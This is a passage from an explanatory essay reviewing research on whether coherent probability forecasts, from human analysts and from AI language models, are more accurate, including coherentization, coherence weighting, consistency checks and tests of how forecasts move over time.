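Mandel and colleagues measured all three with 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes and estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language. Mandel and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, treating the characteristics as independent within each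 tribe. They scored the analysts by the average absolute distance between their estimates and these figures, and ran the same procedure on random numbers for comparison.

| Stage | Analysts' error | Error of random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After coherentization | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After coherentization and equal averaging | 0.09 | about 0.135 in a very large group |

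Coherentization reduced the analysts' error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted judgments of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Giving more weight to coherent analysts in that average made the result slightly worse.

The 61% reduction looks less impressive given that the error of the random numbers also falls, by about 59%. With enough random answers, the average probability for each tribe approaches 0.25, which gives an error of 0.135. An analyst who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would therefore have been more accurate than the average analyst was, even after coherentization. The analysts as a group did know something, though, because larger groups of analysts ranked the four tribes more accurately, while larger sets of random numbers did not.

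Weighting has worked better on questions of fact. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) combined weighting with coherentization and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Their data included answers from 58 undergraduates about 60 topics. On one topic, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either of them was. Mellers and colleagues credit coherence weighting with gains of more than 30% in this and similar studies, but the figure from Karvetski and colleagues also includes the benefit of coherentization.

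Collins and colleagues reanalysed the students' answers to isolate the effect of weighting. They coherentized everyone's probabilities first, then compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. They also used absolute error, because unweighted averaging can't reduce it below the individuals' average error when every correct answer is 0 or 1. If two people give a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2, and the error of their average is 0.3, halfway between. Weighting still cut the error by up to 21.4%.

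That figure probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Absolute error rewards people for exaggerating their confidence, so it isn't a proper score. Collins and colleagues found that the strongest weighting often gave the most weight to people who were both coherent and certain, which pushed the group's answer toward 0 or 1. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra confidence that a proper score would reward less.

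Studies of real forecasts also favor weighting. Collins and colleagues credit a 2008 paper by Predd, Osherson, Kulkarni and Poor with showing that coherence weighting improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) reports the largest test, which used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Each person judged only some of the events, about 30 on average, so the method had to make the whole collection of estimates coherent at once. Adjustment that weighted people by their likely credibility produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the same kind of adjustment without weights. This is good evidence for weighting itself, because both methods made the estimates coherent and drew on a large group.

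### Knowing the rules and knowing the answer

Collins and colleagues offer two explanations for why weighting by coherence works. In some tasks, people get the right answer by following the laws of probability. In others, people who know the answer give coherent judgments even if they have never heard of those laws.

Their example of the first kind is a set of experiments in which 2,858 people judged which of two species a turtle belonged to, given information about its genes. The information was enough to calculate every answer with Bayes' rule. Coherence weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0% compared with equal weighting, but coherence and accuracy were almost the same thing here, because anyone who applied the rule correctly was bound to be both coherent and accurate.

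The tribe experiment is also of this kind, and shows incoherence directly causing error. Half of the analysts used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach. Their four probabilities added up to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other analysts. Their error was also higher, at 0.26 compared with 0.21. Neither difference was statistically significant, but coherentization removed nearly all the gap in accuracy. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this correction may have left little for weighting to add, because everyone had the same information and nobody needed outside knowledge.

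The moon question is of the second kind. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give him a probability of 1, Aldrin 0, and "one or the other" 1, and these answers are coherent because they are true. Someone who is guessing has to remember earlier answers or do arithmetic to make the answers coherent. Weighting therefore worked much better when the students answered one question on each of the 60 topics before returning to any of them. When related questions came one after another, students could see the connection and make their answers agree without knowing which were correct.

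This explanation also accounts for what Collins and colleagues found when they weighted each student's answer on one topic by their coherence on the other 59. The gains were small when related questions were far apart, and almost disappeared when they were together. Coherent answers about the moon showed that a student knew about the moon, but were little guide to how much that student knew about other topics. The turtle experiments gave somewhat better results, because a person who can use Bayes' rule on one problem can usually use it on the next.

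Ho and colleagues' questionnaire predicted accuracy on unrelated questions, so general coherence has some predictive value. The questionnaire may work better because it tests whether people understand the rules of probability, while the students' coherence on other topics mostly reflected which facts they knew.

Weighting people by coherence fails when they are coherent for the wrong reasons. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first answers 0, 1 and 1, which is as coherent as the correct answer. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 0.5 to everything, which happened to be coherent but had an error of about 0.25. The strongest weighting gave these people a lot of influence in any simulated group that included them, so accuracy fell slightly as groups grew from 25 people to 100. Answering 0.5 to everything satisfies the complement rule, but not the rule that the probabilities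 for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the probability for "one or the other". Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left out the complement rule.

### Forecasts decades ahead

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers researchers already knew or would soon learn. Tournament forecasters, for example, predicted whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Even in the experiments with conditional probabilities, participants were given the numbers they needed. None of these studies tested whether people who give coherent probabilities for a long chain of steps are more accurate about events decades later.

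Neither explanation for the success of weighting extends easily to such forecasts. Nobody can supply the correct inputs, such as the probability that AI will learn new jobs as quickly as people do. Nobody knows whether AI will do most office work by 2045, whereas some students did know who first walked on the moon. The best-informed forecasters will probably give intermediate probabilities, which are harder to keep coherent than 0 and 1, so giving coherent forecasters much more weight could favor dogmatic people over knowledgeable ones.

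Coherence weighting may still help remove careless answers from a large survey about the distant future, but it can't settle a disagreement between careful people. If the office-work forecaster lowers her milestone forecast to 0.336, coherence weighting gives her the same weight as the colleague who forecasts 0.03. The group forecast is then about 0.18, the same as a simple average.

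## Are AI systems with more consistent forecasts more accurate?

AI systems whose forecasts contradict each other less have usually been more accurate. This link looks much stronger across AI systems than across individual people, although the main studies each cover only nine to fifteen systems. Making a particular system more coherent has improved its accuracy far less than the differences between systems would suggest.

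Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are well suited to coherence checks, which AI researchers usually call consistency checks. Researchers can ask each question in a separate session, repeat it to measure noise, and cover far more questions than any person would answer. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 responses for their study of stock returns. The best-known tournament for human forecasters resolved only about 500 questions in four years, according to *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 analysis by FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters.

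Coherence is also quicker to measure precisely than accuracy, because outcomes involve luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance gets a squared error of 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. This luck averages out slowly, so detecting half as large a difference in accuracy takes about four times as many questions.

### Ten checks on models from 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers turned them into groups of logically related questions, put each question to the models separately, and applied their ten checks. They treated each pairing of a model with a way of prompting it, either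 for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning, as a forecaster, and compared each forecaster's average incoherence with its Brier score.

The table gives the correlation between incoherence, measured by guaranteed profit, and the Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
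| Chain rule, two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| "A and B" lies within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The chain-rule checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, which is encouraging for anyone who builds forecasts from conditional steps. To pass them, a model has to judge how much one event changes the chance of another, which probably takes some knowledge of the subject. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the total-probability check also requires conditional judgments and predicted accuracy poorly here.

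These correlations are also uncertain, because Paleka and colleagues compared only 14 forecasters on the site questions and 12 on the news questions. With 12 independent forecasters, an observed correlation of 0.71 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9, and one of −0.36 with a true value of zero. The forecasters weren't fully independent, since several were the same model with a different prompt.

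Simple contradictions were common in AI forecasts in 2024. On the site questions, o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of its time, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs. A pair fails if the contradiction is at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models in a later comparison did very well on two simple checks of outcomes belonging to the same event. One was that bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000, and the other was that only one team can win a title. Such checks may now be too easy to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

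Newer models can still give badly inconsistent forecasts when they get related questions in separate sessions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 1 by about 0.22. When exactly one of several outcomes had to happen, the sum of their probabilities typically differed from 1 by about 0.47. The model was also less accurate on the negated questions, with a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.152 on the original questions. A coherent forecaster would have had the same score on both.

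### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar used newer models and a much narrower task. They gave each of 15 models a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. They did this for 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025.

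The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two measures still ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in arbitrage profit by more than chance could easily explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score. Coherence is therefore easier to measure precisely, but this helps forecasters only if more coherent models are also more accurate.

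Coherence probably tracks accuracy unusually well on this task, because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict. A forecaster who ignored each stock's history and gave the four ranges the frequencies of a bell curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 if returns followed that curve, which is in the middle of the models' range. Since there was little to know beyond such frequencies, the accurate models were mostly those that avoided adding errors, and incoherence is one such error. For forecasts with an average arbitrage profit of 0.199, the nearest coherent forecasts would have had a Brier score at least 0.003 lower whatever the stocks did, a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. Questions that require knowledge of politics or technology leave more room for forecasts that are coherent but wrong.

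A smaller concern is that several of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, so they could have seen some of the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B, which came out before the test period, to study how the way of asking for forecasts affects coherence.

When the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, the model's incoherence fell almost to what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the answers less coherent. In other tests, the researchers added a remark that should have made no difference. Incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, and it rose most when they said their "gut" put the probability at around 70%. Such remarks could increase arbitrage profit tenfold. The model gave the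 same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation between answers played little part.

The arbitrage profit therefore depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that a different prompt might change the ranking of two models, even when both get the same questions in the same form. Better information can also make a forecaster less coherent. Adding a real news headline about the company increased the arbitrage profit, though the headline may make some forecasts more accurate. A model that sees all 14 questions at once can also make its answers consistent without knowing anything about the stock.

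### Contradictions of common sense

FutureSearch compared nine AI agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions. Each agent is a language model that spends several minutes searching and reading before it forecasts. The questions come from the company's benchmark, which has 1,907 questions with known outcomes, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*. The agents search a copy of the internet frozen before the events, so they can't look up the answers.

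The company argues that the best agents now rarely break the laws of probability outright, so it looks for a looser kind of inconsistency. Its example is an agent that gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that Russia will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, because Austria is one such country and 7% is less than 8%. But they imply an 87.5% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade another European country. That is absurd, since Austria is far from Russia and many countries are likelier targets. A sensible correction would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot.

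FutureSearch has a language model review each agent's forecasts in groups, identify those that don't fit together, and revise them. The company measures how many percentage points the model moved the forecasts per question. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points, and was also the most accurate. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between revision and the Brier score was 0.85. The amount of revision statistically distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score distinguished 22.

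The revisions also improved every agent's Brier score, although only four of the improvements were statistically significant. The improvements ranged from 0.0003 for Opus 5 to 0.0031 for Sonnet 5, which is about the gap between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. On the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average improvement was 0.0048. Agents whose forecasts needed more revision generally improved more.

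These results are hard to interpret as evidence about coherence, because FutureSearch's method adds the reviewer's own forecast of what is plausible to the agent's forecasts. The judgment that Austria is an unlikely target comes from the reviewer, not from the agent's two numbers. If the agent had also been asked for the chance that Austria would be among the targets of such an invasion, and had answered 1%, its answers would have broken the chain rule, because 1% of 8% is 0.08%, not 7%. A checker could then have found the contradiction without an opinion about Russia.

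The pattern FutureSearch found could also arise if the reviewer is simply a better forecaster than most of the agents. It would then tend to make the largest changes to the least accurate agents' forecasts, and those agents would improve most, even if the reviewer ignored how the questions were related. FutureSearch could test this by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing any related ones, and checking whether accuracy improves as much.

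Nine agents are also too few for a precise correlation. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value as low as about 0.4, and the uncertainty is probably greater because several are versions of the same model. The top result is provisional because the training data for Opus 5 ran until May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, although FutureSearch tested for leaked answers and found none.

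FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in these results. It announced in *The shared world model behind every forecast* that everyone who runs a forecast with its product now gets the revision step. Its agent competes in public tournaments, and FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* ranks it first among 163 bots in a summer 2026 Metaculus contest. But the company has published the revisions for five of the nine agents and the reasons for them, so outsiders can judge whether the revisions correct contradictions or just add better guesses.

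### General ability as a common cause

The simplest explanation for all these correlations is that some models are more capable overall. A model with more knowledge and stronger reasoning will make more accurate forecasts and fewer logical mistakes, even if accuracy and consistency have no effect on each other.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this. For comparison, they correlated the same Brier scores with the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, slightly below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten coherence checks together. Their frequentist measure of incoherence, which compares contradictions with random error, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

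The chain-rule check's correlations with accuracy, 0.92 and 0.71, are well above MMLU's, 0.55 and 0.38. If coherence and accuracy were linked only through what MMLU measures, coherence couldn't correlate with accuracy more strongly than MMLU does. Coherence therefore probably reflects something about forecasting that MMLU misses. That could still be general ability, which MMLU measures imperfectly, and a dozen forecasters are too few to tell.

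Another test that needs no outcomes gives some evidence against a purely common cause. By the law of total probability, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average probability she expects to hold after learning more. If she says 70% now but expects to say 80% after more thought, she should say 80% already. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models follow this rule while they reason. The researchers used a separate model to rate how strongly each model's text supported an answer at different points, and tested whether the earlier rating predicted the direction of the change.

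More consistent forecasts were usually more accurate. On forecasting questions with step-by-step reasoning, a model that started at 0.8 typically moved about 0.02 further upward at each step than one that started at 0.3, so the reasoning tended to reinforce the initial forecast. Brier scores were worse where this tendency was stronger. The association also appeared in regressions that controlled for which model was forecasting, so differences in ability between models can't explain it. However, the models were barely better than chance in these tests, with Brier scores near the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. There was also no reliable link between the tendency and accuracy when models predicted whether a conference would accept a scientific paper.

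If ability does explain most of the correlation, removing a model's contradictions may do little for its accuracy.

### Repairing contradictory forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them more coherent. For each question, their program generated a related one, such as its negation, obtained a forecast for both, and replaced the two forecasts with the coherent pair that a bettor would use to exploit them. It then returned the corrected forecast for the original question. They also applied the correction repeatedly, up to four times.

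The forecasts became more coherent on the rules the program used, with the largest gains on negation, but they did not reliably become more coherent on other rules or more accurate. This is consistent with the theorem that Predd and colleagues proved, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for a group of questions, because the program kept only one answer from each group. A single correction also may not remove the contradiction. If a model gives a question 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6, and a rewording of that 0.7, averaging each of the first two answers with the next one gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

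Yuan and colleagues ran a much more thorough experiment with GPT-5.1. For each question, they had another model write an average of about six related ones, including its negation and a series of broader or narrower versions. They then trained a small language model to read the whole group, along with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each question, and produce new forecasts. The training penalized inaccuracy on earlier questions with known outcomes, incoherence, and large departures from the original forecasts.

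The trained model improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Yuan and colleagues also tested simpler methods and versions of their method with one part removed. The gap in the table is the typical (root mean square) difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities given to an event and its negation.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original | 0.1517 | 0.22 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.1474 | 0 |
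| GPT-5.1, instructed to make the group coherent | 0.1577 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, given the group and its earlier reasoning | 0.1428 | 0.19 |
| Average of ten separate runs | 0.1417 | 0.11 |
| Trained model | 0.1375 | 0.07 |
| Trained model, no penalty for incoherence | 0.1370 | 0.15 |
| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | 0.1382 | 0.11 |
| Trained model, no access to the reasoning | 0.1476 | 0.08 |

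In these results, more coherent forecasts were not consistently more accurate. Two methods produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but one improved the Brier score by less than 3% and the other made it 4% worse. The most accurate forecasts came from a version with no penalty for incoherence, which left a coherence gap twice as large as the full method's, although the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question made no clear difference to accuracy, but removing the reasoning eliminated most of the improvement.

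The gain therefore seems to come mainly from weighing the evidence GPT-5.1 had collected in several runs. When two forecasts contradict each other, a forecaster needs the evidence behind them to decide which one to change. Simply averaging the forecasts from ten runs improved the score by 6.6%, and the difference between averaging and the full method was not statistically significant. Averaging also halved the negation gap, so much of this system's incoherence was noise, unlike GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on the stock questions.

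The penalty for incoherence was still useful because it halved the gap without detectably reducing accuracy, and forecasts are easier to use in decisions when they don't contradict each other. A company planning for an election, for example, can't make much use of forecasts that give a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five.

### Training models to pass

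A developer could also train the forecasting model itself to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. The penalty requires no outcomes or human ratings, and a computer can generate as many groups of related questions as the developer wants. Andrews presents it as an addition to other training methods, because coherence doesn't restrict which beliefs a model holds.

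A model could get a perfect score on the stock questions, for instance, by giving the same bell-curve probabilities for every company on every day. Its forecasts would never contradict each other, but they wouldn't depend on the evidence. Paleka and colleagues also warn of this danger, and both they and Andrews suggest using a second model to search for questions that expose new contradictions. That would stop a model from learning to pass only a few familiar checks, but it couldn't expose forecasts that are coherent but wrong.

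Training a model on a coherence check also makes the check less useful as a test of accuracy. The correlations between coherence and accuracy come mostly from models that, as far as anyone knows, were not trained to pass these checks, so their coherence was a by-product of whatever made them good or bad forecasters. Once a developer rewards coherence directly, a high score may show only that the model has learned to pass the check. A buyer comparing models would then need to know how each developer trained its model, or use checks the developers had not seen.

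Training for accuracy may be a safer way to get coherence, although it doesn't work for every rule. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence but never coherence. The model became considerably more accurate. On Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, applied to questions that resolve by 2028, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15% according to their detailed results but by 44% according to their summary.

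The profit fell by 75% on the check for "A and B" but rose by 46% on the negation check. Someone who tested only negation would have concluded that the training made the model a worse forecaster. The negation check also correlated negatively with accuracy on Paleka and colleagues' news questions. Anyone judging a model by its coherence should therefore use several kinds of check, including chains of conditional questions.

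### Questions that resolve soon

All the evidence that coherence tracks accuracy in AI systems comes from questions that resolved quickly. The stock questions resolved the next day, and most of the others within weeks or months. FutureSearch argues that nothing about its measure favors 30-day questions over 30-year ones. That is true of the calculation, but the measure could still track accuracy less closely over longer periods.

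The company expects more consistent forecasts to be more accurate because it thinks forecasts can be coherent and wrong only if their errors are coordinated, which takes effort. But a single mistaken assumption, such as general optimism about AI, can produce coordinated errors without any effort.

Errors that agree with one another probably matter more in forecasts of distant events. When a question resolves in a month, an agent can look up most of what anyone knows about it, so many of its mistakes will be slips on individual questions, such as a missed article or a misread date. These slips tend to cause contradictions, because the agent is unlikely to make a matching mistake on every related question. For a question about 2045, an agent can look up much less, so its answer depends more on general assumptions about progress, costs and regulation. It is likely to apply those assumptions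 to every related question, which tends to make its errors consistent.

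## What can be checked while the outcome is still years away?

FutureSearch points out that AI systems can't be tested on ten-year forecasts in the obvious way, which is to score forecasts made ten years ago. A tester would have to pose a question as of 2016, but every current model was trained on text about the decade since, so it would be recalling the answer instead of forecasting it. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2016, but the score would apply to that model and not to the ones people use now.

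People's old forecasts are useful only if someone recorded them precisely enough to score, and few long-range ones have had time to resolve. FutureSearch counts 554 resolved questions in eight years for the professional superforecasters at Good Judgment, and about 12,000 on the forecasting site Metaculus in the decade since it began. Metaculus can therefore have scored hardly any ten-year forecasts. Old forecasts also overlap in the events they cover. Fifty forecasts made in 2016 about 2026 all spanned the same pandemic, so they provide less evidence than fifty independent tests would.

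A checker can compare a forecaster's answers about 2045 with one another, with her later answers, and with events that happen sooner.

### Logical checks on distant questions

Paleka and colleagues tested one forecaster, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, on questions whose answers nobody could know yet. They had GPT-4o write 900 questions, dated October 2024, about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028. Their program turned these into 300 groups of related questions for each of ten coherence checks. The forecaster failed the implication check in 7% of groups, the negation check in 49% and the chain-rule check in about two thirds.

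Paleka and colleagues consider such scores the best available proxy for a model's long-term forecasting ability, though with many caveats. The largest is that researchers can't calculate a correlation between coherence and accuracy from one forecaster, even after the questions resolve. To test the proxy, they would need answers from a dozen or more models, saved before 2028. Even that test would cover a range of only about three years.

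Andrews and Sarkar repeated their questions about one-day stock returns, but moved the day 2, 5 or 10 years into the future. They again asked for the probability that the return would fall in a given range, and told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed.

| Day of the return | Mean arbitrage profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years ahead | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
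| 5 years ahead | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years ahead | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The long-range forecasts were more than three times as incoherent as the next-day ones, but incoherence didn't grow between the two-year and ten-year forecasts. The prompt's wording could explain the difference between next-day and long-range forecasts, because the long-range prompt adds several sentences of conditions, and this model became less coherent after much smaller changes, such as a remark about coffee.

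A forecast of a stock's return on one day ten years from now is also unusual among long-range forecasts, because it depends mostly on how much the stock tends to move in a day and very little on what happens over the decade. The exercise shows that anyone can calculate an incoherence score at any range. More coherent forecasters have tended to be more accurate over days and months, but neither study has evidence that this holds years ahead.

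### Longer deadlines

A forecaster's probability that an event will happen by 2035 can't be higher than their probability that it will happen by 2045. Even a forecaster who ignores the deadline and gives the same probability for both dates passes this check. Scope sensitivity is a stricter standard, which Mellers and colleagues describe as calibrating probabilities across differences in region, time and quantity. They list it among the skills that superforecasters acquired.

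The psychologist Daniel Kahneman expected that most forecasters, when asked whether a government would fall within a certain time, would weigh the arguments for and against its fall and then forget about the time. Barbara Mellers tested this with questions about the Assad regime in Syria. Regular forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters gave it 15% and 24%.

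Both pairs of numbers are coherent. But the first pair implies that if the regime survives the first three months, its chance of falling in the next three is (0.41 − 0.40)/0.60, or less than 2%. The superforecasters' numbers imply about 11% for the same period, much closer to their 15% for the first three months. If the risk were constant, a 15% chance over three months would become 28% over six, and a 40% chance would become 64%.

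The laws of probability don't require a constant risk. A regime may face one dangerous battle and be fairly safe afterward, and a technology that hasn't arrived by 2035 may face an obstacle that will also block it for the next decade. So a checker can't call 40% and 41% a contradiction, but can ask why they are so close. Suppose the office-work forecaster, who gave AI a 0.5 chance of doing most office work by 2045, also gave it a 0.48 chance by 2035. Together these imply that if AI misses the first date, it has only a 4% chance of getting there in the next ten years, and she should be able to explain why.

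The Syrian example links scope sensitivity to accuracy only for deadlines a few months away. Someone who distinguishes well between three months and six may still have little idea how the probability of an event within ten years should differ from its probability within twenty.

### Revisions over time

If a forecaster updates her forecast every year, a checker can also examine the changes, which should have no predictable direction. He and colleagues tested this rule on language models as they reasoned. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the same rule to derive a test of how much a forecast should move.

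One measure of the uncertainty in a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

To see why, suppose her forecast is p today and q at the next update. The movement is (q − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

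(2p − 1)(p − q).

She knows p today, and her expected value of q must equal p, so the difference averages zero. The same argument applies to every later update. Uncertainty is zero once the question resolves, so the expected movement from today until then is p(1 − p).

Suppose the question is whether a country will adopt the euro by 2040. It can do so only if voters approve the change in a 2030 referendum, which has a 50% chance of passing. If it passes, adoption has a 40% chance. The forecast therefore starts at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%. Multiplying the probability that the country adopts the euro by the probability that it doesn't gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

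| What happens | Forecast | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum fails | 20%, 0% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Referendum passes, country adopts the euro | 20%, 40%, 100% | 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 |
| Referendum passes, country does not adopt it | 20%, 40%, 0% | 0.3 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 |

The average of the three movements, weighted by their chances, is 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.16. The average would be the same if the news came in a different order, although the paths would be different.

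A forecaster who overreacts to news will exceed this average. If she moves from 20% to 40% and back twice in response to opinion polls before the referendum, she adds another 0.16 of movement and ends up no more certain than she started. The rule also holds over any shorter period, so a checker can compare her movement so far with the fall in her uncertainty so far, without waiting until 2040.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Overreaction also seemed to be a stable trait. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

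Betting markets did better. Odds on the exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, but only 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin excluded very small trades. The baseball site FanGraphs uses an algorithm to update each team's chance of winning during a game. Its forecasts moved about 7% too little, even though Augenblick and Rabin consider the algorithm well calibrated.

### Why one path proves little

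A single forecaster's path on one question is almost never enough to show that she is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit on how often a rational forecaster's total movement can be very large. If her forecast starts at 20%, the chance that its total movement exceeds about 2.2 is at most 5%. Exceeding that would take about two dozen swings between 20% and 50%.

Low movement on a single question doesn't show that a forecaster is updating too little. Suppose she gives a volcano a 20% chance of erupting in the next 20 years, with the same risk each year. If it stays quiet, she should lower her forecast by about one percentage point a year, so her total movement, the sum of the squared changes, will be only about 0.002. The average movement across all outcomes is 0.16, but almost all of that comes from the one case in five where the volcano erupts and her forecast jumps to 100%.

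A checker therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement across all forecasts is at least 3. A question that starts at 20% and runs until it resolves contributes 0.16 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 19 such questions. Few people will keep updating that many forecasts for decades.

The test also can't detect a wrong starting forecast. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters responded correctly to evidence but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 series of forecasts, the test flagged them 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for faultless forecasters. Someone who says 20% every year whatever happens also passes until the question resolves, because neither her forecast nor her uncertainty changes.

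The test works for probabilities but not for dates given alone. A ten-year shift in a forecaster's expected arrival date for a technology is huge if she had been sure of the date to within two years, but small if her range covered a century. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revised estimates could be very likely for some rational forecaster. Anyone testing a forecaster's updates should therefore ask for the probability of arrival by a fixed year.

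### Events that resolve first

Conditional forecasts about an earlier event tell a checker in advance how an update should look. Suppose the office-work forecaster chooses the event that some large bank has AI do most of its office work by 2030. She gives this a probability of 0.4. She puts the 2045 milestone at 0.7 if it happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Her forecast today should then be

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46.

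Her direct forecast of 0.5 is therefore slightly too high, or one of the other three numbers is wrong. If she settles on 0.46, she also commits to updating at the end of 2030, to 0.7 if a bank has done it and to 0.3 if none has, apart from the effect of other news.

These updates satisfy the movement rule. Her expected squared movement is 0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16² = 0.038. Her uncertainty is 0.248 today and will be 0.21 whether or not the event happens, so it also falls by 0.038. Learning the outcome would remove about 15% of her uncertainty about the milestone.

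A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent today may still not update as she said she would. Suppose her forecast is 0.46 now and she says it would be 0.7 if a bank succeeds. If the bank succeeds and she stays at 0.46, she may have meant the 0.7 but then seen discouraging news elsewhere, or she may never have believed it. One event isn't enough to tell which. Over many events the other news should average out, so if she regularly moves less than she said she would, she probably didn't mean her conditional forecasts.

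For the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin and colleagues collected forecasts like these about human extinction from AI by 2100. In their main survey, they asked eight superforecasters for the probability of extinction, the probability of each earlier event, and the probability of extinction if the event happened. They didn't ask for the probability of extinction if the event didn't happen, which follows from the other three by arithmetic. The survey software prompted people to revise their answers if the event's contribution to the risk was greater than the total risk.

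That catches impossible answers but is a weak check of coherence, because the missing probability can take whatever value makes the others agree. If nobody had asked the office-work forecaster for her 0.3, she could have kept her direct forecast of 0.5, which would have implied about 0.37 in its place.

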